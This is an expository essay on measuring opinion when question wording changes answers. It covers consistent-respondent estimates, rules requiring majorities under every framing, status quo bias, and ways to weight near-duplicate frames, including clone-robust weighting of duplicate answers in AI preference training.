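Goldin and Reck (2019), in *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects*, conclude that randomising the frame and pooling the answers generally doesn't measure anything useful. Their conclusion is fair if the aim is to find out what people with settled views think, but too harsh if the pollster wants to measure the balance of considerations in the public, as Zaller and Feldman do.

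### What if some people move against the frame?

The fourth assumption does a lot of the work, and for political questions it is not obviously true. A phrase such as "pro-life" might attract some respondents and put others off. Every row of this table would produce the same split-ballot results, 65 percent for X under frame 1 and 45 percent under frame 2:

| People who move against the frames | X under both | Y under both | All consistent respondents | Share of them who prefer X |
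|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35 | 80 | 56% |
| 10 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 58% |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 63% |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 75% |
| 35 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

So without the assumption, the share who would choose X both times could be anything from 10 to 45 percent. But X leads among consistent respondents in every row, and Goldin and Reck prove that this holds generally. The formula counts people who move against the frames as consistent respondents, half of them on each side, which pulls the estimate towards 50 percent but never past it. So the formula gives the right majority among consistent respondents but may understate its size. *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (Goldin and Reck 2016), an earlier version of their survey paper, also reports that when frames push people in different directions, their estimate is less biased than the usual pooled one.

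Without the fourth assumption, true support for X in the whole population could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent in this example. Most people could even prefer Y while X wins under both frames. If X gets 65 percent under one frame and 55 percent under the other, as few as 20 percent might choose X under both, and the remaining 80 percent might all be switchers who really prefer Y. This would be a strange public, but a split-ballot survey can't rule it out. A pollster can look for subgroups whose answers shift in the opposite direction from the one the assumption predicts. Finding one would refute the assumption, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

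A more serious problem is that people can look consistent by chance. In the imaginary public whose members each have six pros and four cons and answer from one picked at random, 75 percent said yes under one frame and 43 percent under the other. Applying the formula to these figures gives 68 percent consistent, with 63 percent of those supporting the proposal. But nobody in this public has a settled view. If each person drew afresh for each frame, 32 percent would say yes twice and 14 percent would say no twice. Anyone relying on Goldin and Reck's third assumption would then mistake these chance matches for preferences.

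The third assumption also fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. Someone who always ticks the top box will look consistent if X is always at the top. Varying the order of the answers across frames easily fixes that problem, but a misunderstanding that every wording produces would still go unnoticed.

### Do switchers want what everyone else wants?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to pension records from a large American health care and insurance firm. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan, and 49.1 percent did. After that, the firm enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9 percent participated. The firm did not assign the two systems at random, but the people it hired before and after the change were similar in pay, age and other respects. Participation was higher under automatic enrolment in every subgroup.

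By the formula, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those wanted to be in the plan. What the other 36.8 percent wanted depends on what one assumes about them:

| Assumption about switchers | Switchers who want the plan | All employees who want it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
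| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The third row is a form of reweighting. Goldin and Reck estimated preferences separately for each group of similar employees, then weighted each estimate by the group's share of the workforce. The last row comes from a model in which choosing actively takes effort, so people accept the default unless they care enough about the alternative. In this model, switchers are the people closest to indifference, and they divide more evenly between the options than everyone else does.

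The second row is almost certainly wrong, because groups with more consistent employees also wanted the plan more. Compared with employees earning under $20,000, those earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent, and the consistent ones were about 41 points more likely to want the plan. Among the youngest and lowest-paid, most of the consistent employees preferred to stay out. They may have had a good reason, since employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed in the job for two years, and the groups that wanted the plan least also tended to leave before then.

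In another case, the choices of consistent people were an excellent guide to what was best for the switchers. Rea (2017) describes a study of the telemarketing firm Suntasia, which had charged hundreds of thousands of customers an average of $239 each for essentially worthless subscriptions. During a federal lawsuit, a court had some customers' subscriptions end unless they asked to continue, while others had to cancel by phone or by post. In the first group 99.8 percent ended their subscriptions, and in the second only 36.4 percent did. If the groups were comparable, about 37 percent of customers were consistent, and over 99 percent of those wanted to cancel. We can safely assume that the switchers were also better off without a worthless subscription, so extrapolating to them gives the right answer. Value questions rarely allow such an independent check.

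Which people switch also depends on the framing. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025), the published version of *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving*, reports a Dutch experiment in which people could keep, suspend or double their pension contributions. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. But the suspension default mostly moved people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default moved patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people. A link between preference and suggestibility measured with one pair of frames may therefore not hold for another.

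Some people who switched their answer to match a default may have done so because it suited them, since people with low incomes and large pensions have an obvious reason to save less. But *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* (Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef, 2020) found that people chose a default just as often when it may not have suited them. So what people who switch choose under a frame is weak evidence of what they would want without it.

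These studies are about money rather than values. The closest evidence on opinions is that the word "welfare" has a stronger effect on Republicans. If that means more of them change their answers, a count of consistent respondents on that question would include too few Republicans, and a pollster should at least reweight by party.

Goldin and Reck also suggest an experiment that would reveal some switchers' preferences directly. The researcher randomly assigns some people to conditions in which the frame affects them less, for example by making the default easier to reject. In their invented example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. Normally 40 percent agree when they have to opt in and 65 percent when they have to opt out, so 75 percent are consistent, and 53 percent of those agree. Under the easier conditions, 45 percent agree when they have to opt in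 and 50 percent when they have to opt out, so 95 percent are consistent. Only a quarter of the newly consistent people want to share their data, so agreement among all consistent people falls to 47 percent, and the majority of them now refuse.

This works only if the new conditions don't change people's preferences. A shorter form probably won't change them, but extra time to think about a moral question might, as Wilson's experiments on giving reasons suggest.

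### Does leaving out switchers take away their vote?

Counting only consistent respondents ignores everyone whose answer depends on the frame, which on the 2018 welfare question means at least half the public. These switchers are unlikely to be a random half. In the pension records they were disproportionately low-paid. Germany's introduction of automatic pension enrolment for low-income employees raised participation by 23 percentage points, and Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that the effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. A method that drops switchers may therefore drop the poor and the badly informed. Elections don't test voters for consistency, and someone who is ambivalent or has thought about the matter for ten seconds still has one vote. People who abstain have decided to stay out, but switchers have not. The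 same objection would apply to an AI developer who discarded inconsistent raters.

One possible defence is that people who answer inconsistently have no preference that deserves weight, so the count leaves out nothing. Goldin and Reck mention this view, and anyone who holds it needs only their first formula. The view is plausible for a respondent who has never thought about the issue, but much less so for someone torn between free speech and public safety, who cares about both and may have thought harder than the people who answer quickly.

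A better defence of leaving switchers out is that the alternatives are not much more respectful of them. If a poll uses a single wording, whoever writes the question in effect decides how the 20 switchers answer. Averaging across the wordings splits their answers evenly, whichever way they lean. Leaving them out at least avoids inventing answers for them. But the 45 consistent supporters of X are still not a majority of the hundred people, and a pollster who reports "56 percent" without adding "of those with a settled view" is misleading the public.

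Reweighting answers part of the objection. Suppose half of a hundred people are well informed about an issue and half are not:

| Group | Consistent, for X | Consistent, for Y | Switchers | X's share of consistent respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 27 | 18 | 5 | 60% |
| Less informed | 7 | 13 | 30 | 35% |
| Everyone | 34 | 31 | 35 | 52% |

X wins narrowly among consistent respondents, but only because the less informed half supplies just 20 of the 65. If we assume that the switchers in each group divide as its consistent members do, 47.5 percent of the whole public supports X, and it loses. So the objection can matter in practice, and researchers can address it without asking further questions if their survey records the right characteristics.

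The correction depends on a guess about the 30 less informed switchers, whose views it infers from 20 other people. If 44 percent of them preferred X instead of 35 percent, X would win. The correction also fails when strength of feeling determines who switches and the pollster hasn't measured it. In the original hundred-person example, suppose that all 45 supporters of X feel strongly, while 35 supporters of Y feel strongly and another 20 only mildly. If the frames move only the mild supporters, every switcher prefers Y. Y has a majority of 55 to 45 overall, but X leads by 56 to 44 percent among consistent respondents. Weighting by age, income or education would not reveal this unless those characteristics were correlated with strength of feeling.

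A pollster who doubts the model can instead publish the range, which in this example is 45 to 65 percent and so does not show which option has a majority. If more than half of respondents chose X even under the frame least favourable to it, and no frame pushed anyone away from the option it favoured, X would have a majority whatever the switchers wanted.

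## What happens if only majorities that survive every framing count?

A pollster could accept an answer only if it wins under every framing, instead of estimating what the switchers want. This rule has two versions that are easy to confuse. The weaker version requires a frame-invariant majority, which can be made up of different people under each frame. The stricter version requires a consistent majority, meaning that more than half of all respondents are consistent supporters of the answer.

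A consistent majority is always frame-invariant, because the same people form a majority each time. The reverse is not true, as three people and two frames are enough to show:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No |
| Person 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Person 3 | No | Yes |

Yes wins by two to one under both frames, but only person 2 says yes both times. With three frames, yes can win by two to one every time even if nobody says yes every time. This happens when each of the three people says no under a different frame.

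A split-ballot survey can show that a majority is frame-invariant, but it can rarely show that one is consistent. The share of consistent supporters can't exceed the answer's support under its least favourable frame, and it can be much lower, because different people may reject the answer under different frames. Without further assumptions, a consistent majority is guaranteed only if the percentages opposed under each frame add up to less than 50, so average support must exceed 75 percent with two frames, 90 percent with five and 95 percent with ten. With two frames, the two versions of the rule agree if Goldin and Reck's monotonicity assumption holds, because everyone who chooses the answer under the less favourable frame would also choose it under the other.

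Asking everyone under every frame would remove the need for assumptions, but random variation in people's answers would become a problem. Suppose the frames have no effect on the earlier imaginary public, whose members draw each answer at random from six pros and four cons. About 60 percent say yes each time, so yes has a frame-invariant majority however many frames the pollster uses. But only 36 percent say yes twice in a row, and only 8 percent say yes five times in a row. A pollster who required a consistent majority would wrongly conclude that support for the proposal depended on the wording. The looser version is therefore more practical, though most of the arguments about the rule apply to both.

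### Why would anyone want so strict a rule?

One argument comes from the philosophy of science. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models, each with different simplifications, and trusting the results they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote (quoted in Harris 2021, *The epistemic value of independent lies*). *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) places the idea in a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one result. If every wording of a value question distorts the answer in its own way, an answer that wins under all of them is unlikely to come from any one distortion.

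Agreement among frames is stronger evidence when the frames are more independent. Suppose a frame shows a majority for X 80 percent of the time if most people really favour X, and 20 percent of the time if they don't. Starting from even odds, one frame with a majority for X raises the odds that most people favour it to 4 to 1. Five independent frames that all show a majority for X raise them to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, while five copies of the same frame leave them at 4 to 1. Harris argues that this kind of independence can't satisfactorily justify robustness analysis even for scientific models. Frames that one team drafts from the same newspaper coverage are unlikely to be more independent than those models. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had earlier complained that robustness lacks a proper definition, according to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010).

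Even if the frames are perfectly independent, this argument does not justify requiring a majority in every frame. If four of the five frames show a majority for X and one doesn't, the odds are still 64 to 1 that most people favour X, but the rule returns no verdict. Wimsatt opens with a passage in which the philosopher Charles Peirce says that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The rule resembles the chain, because the result from any single frame can block a majority.

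A better argument for the rule is that it protects against manipulation, though it only stops people from using a favourable wording to win a change, not from using one to block a change. If ending Houston's affirmative action programmes had required a majority under both wordings, nobody could have ended them by choosing a favourable question. But the council changed the wording to save the programmes, and the rule would have saved them too.

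That asymmetry may be welcome when the change is coercive. One reason the political scientist Adam Przeworski gives for favouring one option in advance is that some errors are worse than others. Courts presume innocence because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Similarly, if most people support banning a rally only when the question mentions public safety, officials have a weak mandate for silencing the speakers. The argument is less persuasive when doing nothing also hurts people, as it may when the question is whether to spend more on the poor.

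### What does the default decide?

In the hundred-person example, X wins by 65 to 35 under frame 1 but loses by 45 to 55 under frame 2. Neither option wins under both frames, so the default stands, whether it is X or Y. The stricter version gives the same result, because X has 45 consistent supporters and Y has 35, and either would need 51.

With two frames, a change needs average support of more than 50 percent plus half the gap in support between the frames. The gap in the example is 20 points, so X would need an average above 60 percent, and it has 55. On the 2018 welfare question the gap is about 50 points, so more spending would need an average of about 75 percent. In effect, the rule requires a supermajority, and a larger one the more the wording changes people's answers. Requiring more support where opinion is less settled makes some sense, but it also means that whoever selects the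 frames sets the threshold.

Schwartzberg observes in *Counting the Many* that people who lose under supermajority rules often complain of an excessive bias towards the status quo. The complaint has merit here, because the status quo could not win a majority under every framing either. If Y is already in force, it stays in force with 35 percent support under one of the framings.

A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 helps to identify what the rule gives up. It concerns ordinary votes between two options, and Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, sets out its conditions:

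- **Anonymity:** if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied and gains a vote from its rival, it wins outright.

Only majority rule satisfies all three conditions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches the proof. When the votes are equal, anonymity and neutrality require a tie. Suppose that under some other rule B wins or ties with 40 votes to A's 60. By anonymity and neutrality, A must also win or tie with 40 votes to B's 60. If 20 of B's voters then switch to A, positive responsiveness makes A the outright winner by 60 to 40. This contradicts the assumption that B wins or ties with those numbers, so no such rule can satisfy all three conditions.

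The theorem does not apply directly to a rule that uses several answers from each person, but its conditions are still useful. If "no verdict" counts as a tie, the frame rule is neutral, because X and Y face the same test. It is not positively responsive, because if X gained another supporter under frame 2, bringing its total there to 46, the tie would remain. If a default breaks the tie, there is always a decision, but the rule is no longer neutral, because the default can win with answers that would not be enough for its rival.

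May's conditions also count against requiring a consistent majority. The 2023 version of the theorem allows for voters who rank the two options equally. If we treat the 20 switchers as such voters, the conditions require X to win by 45 to 35, the comparison Goldin and Reck make. Requiring 51 consistent supporters would then violate one of the conditions.

### Is it reasonable to stay put when the frames disagree?

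Economists have studied individuals who decide by a similar rule. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, describes a 1986 model by Truman Bewley of people who don't know the probabilities of events and so consider a range of possible beliefs. They prefer one option to another only if it is better under every belief in the range. Their preferences are therefore incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep what they have unless they prefer something else.

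Suppose someone thinks a ticket has between a 40 and a 70 percent chance of paying £180, so its average value is between £72 and £126. They won't buy the ticket for £100, but if they already have it, they won't sell it for £100 either. The rule that a change must win under every frame works the same way, with frames in place of beliefs and a public in place of the person.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, develop a related model of status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because one already has it. They prove that people who satisfy certain conditions choose as if they scored every option on several criteria. When there is no status quo, these people choose the option with the highest total score. When there is one, they choose the option with the highest total among those that score at least as well as the status quo on every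 criterion.

If each frame is a criterion and the number of supporters is the score, X totals 110 in the hundred-person example and Y totals 90, so X wins when there is no status quo. But if Y is already in place, it stays, because X loses 45 to 55 under frame 2. A pollster who followed this model would use the cross-frame average to choose between two new policies and the stricter rule to decide whether to replace an old one. This is an attractive compromise, though few public decisions lack a status quo.

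However, a model of how people choose does not show that they choose well. Masatlioglu and Ok cite a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch in which about half of the participants picked a particular good when choosing freely between two, but around 90 percent kept it when they received it first and could exchange it. They also note that the status quo is itself a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. The method is meant to free the result from framing, but it removes the influence of one wording only to give decisive influence to the status quo.

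Nebel (2015) argues in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, partly because it can be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. If so, there may be a good case for protecting an old library from a narrow or fragile majority. But that case depends on the library being valuable, so it doesn't extend to a bad law that happens to be in force.

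### How could someone use the frames to block a change?

Adding a frame can remove a verdict but never create one, because an answer must win under every frame to count. This gives people who want to protect the default a reason to keep proposing frames, and people who want a change a reason to keep the set small.

The second column of the table below shows the chance that a change survives if it wins each frame independently with probability 0.8. Real results tend to be correlated across frames, so the chance would usually fall more slowly as frames are added. The last column assumes instead that exactly 55 percent of the public supports the change under every frame, and that the pollster divides 1,000 respondents equally among the frames.

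| Number of frames | Chance of survival if each frame has an 80% chance of a majority | Chance of survival if true support is always 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 11% | 13% |

In the last column, the wording makes no difference. The change fails because each frame gets fewer respondents, so at least one small group is more likely to contain a majority against it by chance. A pollster can reduce this problem by interviewing more people, or by letting a frame block the change only when support is below half by more than the margin of error.

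Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, studies a similar structure in government. He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes, sometimes to nothing. But adding one whose position lies between those of the existing players makes no difference, because any change they all prefer will suit the new player too. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".

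Similarly, apart from sampling error, only the frame with the lowest support matters. Adding "caring for the poor" to the 1984 welfare wordings was enough to turn the average into a majority for more spending. It would not have changed the result under a rule that required a majority under every frame, because support under "welfare" would still have fallen far short. The rule is therefore much harder than an average to manipulate with near-copies, but easier to manipulate with a single extreme wording. Someone who wanted to block more spending would need only one new frame, such as "taking more of your taxes for welfare", if they could get it accepted.

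Fixing the set of frames before anyone sees the results would stop people from adding a hostile frame later to overturn a majority they dislike, but they could still include one at the start. A pollster could exclude frames that mislead people, as Bernheim and Rangel allow, but whoever decides which frames are misleading could then create a verdict by removing one.

### Do majorities that survive every frame fit together?

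With three or more options, even perfectly stable opinions can produce majorities that run in a circle. Suppose a city has money for one project, and nobody's ranking depends on the frame:

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Hospitals | Schools | Police |
| One third | Schools | Police | Hospitals |
| One third | Police | Hospitals | Schools |

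Two thirds of the public prefer hospitals to schools, two thirds prefer schools to police, and two thirds prefer police to hospitals. All three majorities are frame-invariant and consistent. Bernheim and Rangel's proof that one person's unambiguous choices cannot form a cycle does not extend to majorities, because the majority for each pair is a different group of people. A default does not settle the matter either, because whichever project is the default, two thirds of the public would replace it with another under every frame, and then replace that one too.

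### What should happen when there is no verdict?

When neither option has a majority that survives rewording, the simplest response is for a pollster to publish the results for both frames and say so. This is more honest than choosing one of the numbers, and it may be all a newspaper or researcher needs. But it does not help an official who has to act. If a city can't decide whether to end a programme, the programme continues, so "no verdict" has the same effect as a decision to keep it.

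Officials could instead let another procedure decide the question, such as a vote in the legislature or a second public vote after a period of debate. Similarly, according to Posner's *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg would require constitutional amendments to win majority votes in the legislature at separate times and then be ratified. Posner objects that this just uses majority rule to favour the status quo. The delay could still be worthwhile if it gave people time to hear the considerations that the other frames bring to mind.

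A fallback also gives people a new reason to manipulate the frames. Someone who expects to win in the legislature but lose a public vote could try to add a hostile frame so that the public vote returns no verdict. People already choose between procedures in this way. Tsebelis describes how President Mitterrand of France refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government, whose majority then avoided his veto by introducing the same measures in parliament as laws. And if the fallback is another vote with a single wording, its result can again depend on how the question is worded.

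Another response is to keep the default but choose it for reasons unrelated to the poll. This works best where one mistake is clearly worse than the other, as with criminal guilt or an irreversible change. The default then need not be the status quo. Przeworski notes that supermajority rules have no logical connection to the status quo, so a society that values free speech could require a speech ban to win under every frame even if the ban was already law. Supporters of the ban would have to defend it again, which is a much larger demand than asking reformers to make their case.

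For many questions, though, there is no agreed default. If prices rise by 5 percent, "no change" in aid to the poor could mean the same number of dollars or the same purchasing power. People who want lower spending will prefer the first meaning, and people who want higher spending will prefer the second. A pollster could ask the public which default to use, but the answer might depend on how the question is framed.

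The remaining option is to require a majority under nearly all frames instead of all of them. Economists have tried both standards when looking for causes of economic growth. Ross Levine and David Renelt counted a variable, such as a measure of education, as robust only if its effect kept the same sign and stayed statistically significant whichever other variables were included. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, applied this kind of test to 59 variables, with 30,856 regressions for each, and 58 failed. The failures included some variables that were significant in 90 or even 99 percent of the regressions and others that were significant in fewer than 1 percent. He then required only that at least 95 percent of the distribution of estimates for a variable, weighted by how well each regression fitted the data, lie on one side of zero, and 21 of the 59 passed.

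A similar change would make a large difference to polls. If a proposal wins each of ten frames independently with probability 0.8, it has an 11 percent chance of winning all ten, 38 percent of winning at least nine and 68 percent of winning at least eight. One eccentric or badly written frame could no longer block a proposal. The looser rule also fits the evidence argument better, since one contrary result among many is weak evidence against a majority.

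The drawback is that near-copies matter again. Suppose a proposal must win under at least 90 percent of frames, and it wins under all eight in use. Opponents could block it by adding two near-copies of one hostile wording, because it would then win under only eight of ten. Its supporters could then add ten near-copies of a friendly wording, and it would pass with 18 of 20.

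## How should framings be weighted when some are nearly copies?

Adding near-copies of a frame can change which option wins on average. In the hundred-person example, X gets 65 percent under frame 1 and 45 percent under frame 2, an average of 55 percent. If someone adds three light rewordings of frame 2 and each also gives 45 percent, the average becomes (65 + 4 × 45)/5, or 49 percent. X then loses, although nobody has changed their mind and the poll contains hardly any new information.

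X's average is 45 plus 20 times frame 1's share of the total weight, so X has a majority only if frame 1 gets more than a quarter of the weight. Equal weighting gives frame 1 half the weight when there are two frames and a fifth when there are five, so X has a majority in the first case but not in the second. A team that drafts five versions of a question may easily write four that resemble each other without meaning to, and so may a language model.

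### What each set of weights aims at

A pollster could instead weight frames by how often they occur in public debate, by how experts or members of the public rate them, by how precisely the survey measured each result, or by how much they differ from one another. The table shows each method applied to the original two frames and then to all five. In this hypothetical example, 30 percent of newspaper articles use the language of frame 1, raters give frame 1 a score of 8 out of 10 and each of the others 5, and 1,000 people answer under each frame.

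| Weights | What the average aims at | X, two frames | X, five frames | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Support under the poll's own mix of frames | 55% | 49% | Anyone who can add a frame |
| Frequency in debate | Support under the wordings people usually meet | 51% | 51% | Campaigns and media that repeat a phrase |
| Ratings | Support under wordings that raters think are good | 57% | 51% | Whoever picks the raters, and the raters themselves |
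| Precision | A single figure common to all the frames | 55% | 49% | Whoever decides how many people see each frame |
| Similarity | Support across an even spread of possible wordings | 55% | About 55% | Whoever decides how to measure similarity |

Frequency weights work like the weights pollsters use when a sample contains too few young people. Copies share the weight of the wording they copy, so adding them doesn't change the result. The result is also easy to interpret as the answer people would give if asked in the terms they normally hear. But frequency weights favor whoever can afford to repeat a phrase. If a campaign raised frame 2's share of the coverage from 70 to 80 percent, X would fall to 49 percent.

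Weighting frames by ratings can help when some are plainly loaded. But if raters judge each frame separately, four mediocre copies can together outweigh one good frame, and in this example X would lose its majority if a fifth copy were added. Raters may also give higher scores to wordings they guess will help their side.

Precision weighting weights each result by the inverse of its sampling variance. This makes sense when all the results estimate the same figure, but framing effects are evidence that they don't. A pollster who gave frame 2 four times as many respondents as frame 1 would bring X down to 49 percent even if no frames were copied. Lopsided results also gain weight, because the variance of a percentage shrinks near 0 and 100. With equal samples, a frame that produced 95 percent support would count more than five times as much as one that produced 45 percent.

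The random-effects model mostly fixes this by adding the variance between frames. If the standard deviation between frames is 10 points, a frame with 1,000 respondents gets only about 7 percent more weight than one with 250. But the weights are then nearly equal again, so copies regain their influence. The underlying mistake is to treat near-copies as independent draws. If the errors of *k* frames have a correlation of ρ with one another, those frames carry as much information as

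*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, frame 2 and its three copies are worth 1.08 frames between them, and X's average is 54.6 percent. So there is a statistical case for similarity weights even when nobody is trying to cheat, though the pollster has to get ρ from somewhere.

### From cloned candidates to cloned questions

Voting theorists have studied a related problem since the 1980s. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with the story of Tideman's run for class treasurer at age 12. Tideman was running against Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split her vote. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

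Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or tied with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the group wins or whether any particular outsider wins. Plurality voting fails this test because clones take votes from each other. The Borda rule, which gives candidates a point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot, fails in the opposite direction, because a candidate gains when a twin is added that every voter ranks just below it. Averaging across framings is more like the Borda rule, since copies of a framing pull the average toward that framing's result.

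Near-copies are easier to handle when they are frames than when they are candidates. People in the example choose between X and Y, and each frame adds one result to the total, so four copies of a frame resemble one person voting four times. An election can't give people less weight for resembling their neighbours, because voters have a claim to equal treatment, but frames have no such claim, so near-copies can count for less.

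Exact copies are easy to spot and delete. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found no exact clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates. Near-clones are harder to handle. Delemazure proves that a rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can't be fully independent of near-clones, however near they are, because the few voters who rank another candidate between the near-clones may decide a close contest.

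Some voting rules still do fairly well in practice. In one dataset, groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. When four of the five ranked two statements next to each other, removing one of the two left the outcome unchanged in 85 percent of cases under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers its votes. Under the Borda rule, the outcome was unchanged in 71 percent of cases.

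Reducing a frame's weight gradually as it becomes more similar to others would be better than deleting near-copies at a fixed cut-off. If the pollster deletes any frame that shares at least 90 percent of its words with another, people can submit frames that share 89 percent.

### Sharing weight between neighbours

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) develop a general method for weighting items when some are nearly copies. They treat items as points with a distance between each pair and look for a rule that gives any finite set of points weights adding up to 1. They mainly apply it to benchmarks, the collections of tasks researchers use to compare AI models, where several similar tasks can skew the overall score.

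They also name the questions in voting advice applications, websites that match voters with candidates by comparing their answers on policy. This use is the closest to survey frames. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recommender Systems for Democracy* that asking a question and then its negation effectively doubles the question's weight. They did not test this on Smartvote, the Swiss application they studied, but they found that choosing questions to suit a party could increase how often the site recommended that party by more than 261 percent.

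Applied to frames, Berriaud and Wattenhofer's requirements are:

- **Positivity:** every frame gets some weight.
- **Symmetry:** frames in interchangeable positions get the same weight, so if all the frames are equally far apart, the weights are equal.
- **Clone fairness:** two very similar frames get nearly the same weight.
- **Continuity:** small changes to the frames cause only small changes in the weights.
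- **Locality:** adding a near-copy of one frame has almost no effect on the weights of distant frames.

A pollster might want a stronger condition than locality, that a frame and its near-copies together keep the weight the frame had alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer call this class continuity and show that, given symmetry, it conflicts with clone fairness. Suppose frame 1 is far from three near-copies, 2a, 2b and 2c, where 2b and 2c differ by a comma and 2a differs from both by a word. Class continuity requires 2b and 2c together to get about as much weight as 2a, and all three together to get about as much as frame 1. Frame 1 therefore gets about a half, 2a a quarter, and 2b and 2c an eighth each. But 2a is also a near-copy of 2b, so clone fairness requires their weights to be almost equal. If the three copies were equally far apart, each would get a sixth.

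Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and give up class continuity. This is not obviously the right choice for a poll. If the three copies all give 45 percent, dividing their combined weight differently among them does not change the average. Fairness between copies matters when a near-copy gives a different result, because without it someone could write a near-copy that takes most of the original's weight.

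Their method draws a ball of radius *r* around each point. Every location inside the balls divides its volume equally among the points whose balls cover it, and a point's weight is its share of the total. In symbols,

weight of *x* = (1/*V*) ∫ 1/*n*(*z*) d*z*

where the integral runs over the ball around *x*, *n*(*z*) is the number of balls that cover location *z*, and *V* is the volume that all the balls cover together.

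On a line, the balls are intervals of length 2*r*. In this example, *r* is 1, frame 1 is at position 10, frame 2 is at 0, and frame 2's copies are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The interval around frame 1 is 2 units long, and the other four intervals together cover 2.3 units. Frame 1 therefore gets 2/4.3, or 47 percent of the weight, and X's average is 54 percent instead of 49.

Copying a frame can still take weight from moderately similar frames. Suppose frames A and B are 1 unit apart and frame C is far away. With the same radius, A and B get 30 percent each and C gets 40 percent. If someone adds an exact copy of B, A falls to 27 percent, B and its copy together get 33 percent, and C stays at 40 percent. Even unlimited copies of B could not push A below 20 percent, because half of A's interval lies outside B's.

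Similarity weights protect against repeated frames, but not against a one-sided choice of different frames. Instead of copying one frame, someone who wants X to lose would do better to write four that all favour Y but lie more than 2 units apart. Each would get full weight, and X's average would be back at 49 percent.

Calculating the weights exactly is impractical with many frames in many dimensions, but random sampling gives good estimates. By Berriaud and Wattenhofer's formula, about 3 million random points per frame are enough to estimate all the weights of ten frames to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, which takes little computation.

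### Duplicate answers in AI training

AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to estimate a reward for each answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the rewards that the standard method produces. That method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, so an answer benefits from extra copies of a rival it usually beats.

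Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If *w*(*x*) is the weight of answer *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often people prefer *x* to *y*, their estimator chooses the rewards *r* that minimise

−Σ *w*(*x*)*w*(*y*)*p*(*x*, *y*) log[e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*))] + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*x*)*r*(*x*)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of answers and measures how badly the rewards predict people's choices. The second keeps the rewards from becoming too large, and λ sets how strongly it does so. This approximates what the standard method would do if the data contained every possible answer. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates have little effect on the result if people value similar answers similarly.

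One experiment used the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of judge, who made up 40, 30 and 30 percent of the population. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard method gave romance the highest reward. In a second dataset, some answers focused on restaurants, a near-copy of food, and art came top instead. This happened because, going by the judges' stated interests, 70 percent of them prefer art to food but only 40 percent prefer romance to food, so extra answers about food help art more. With the weighted method, the rewards barely changed between the two datasets.

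The experiment used simulated judges, one request and a planted duplicate. It shows that duplicates can change the outcome, but Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often this happens in real training data.

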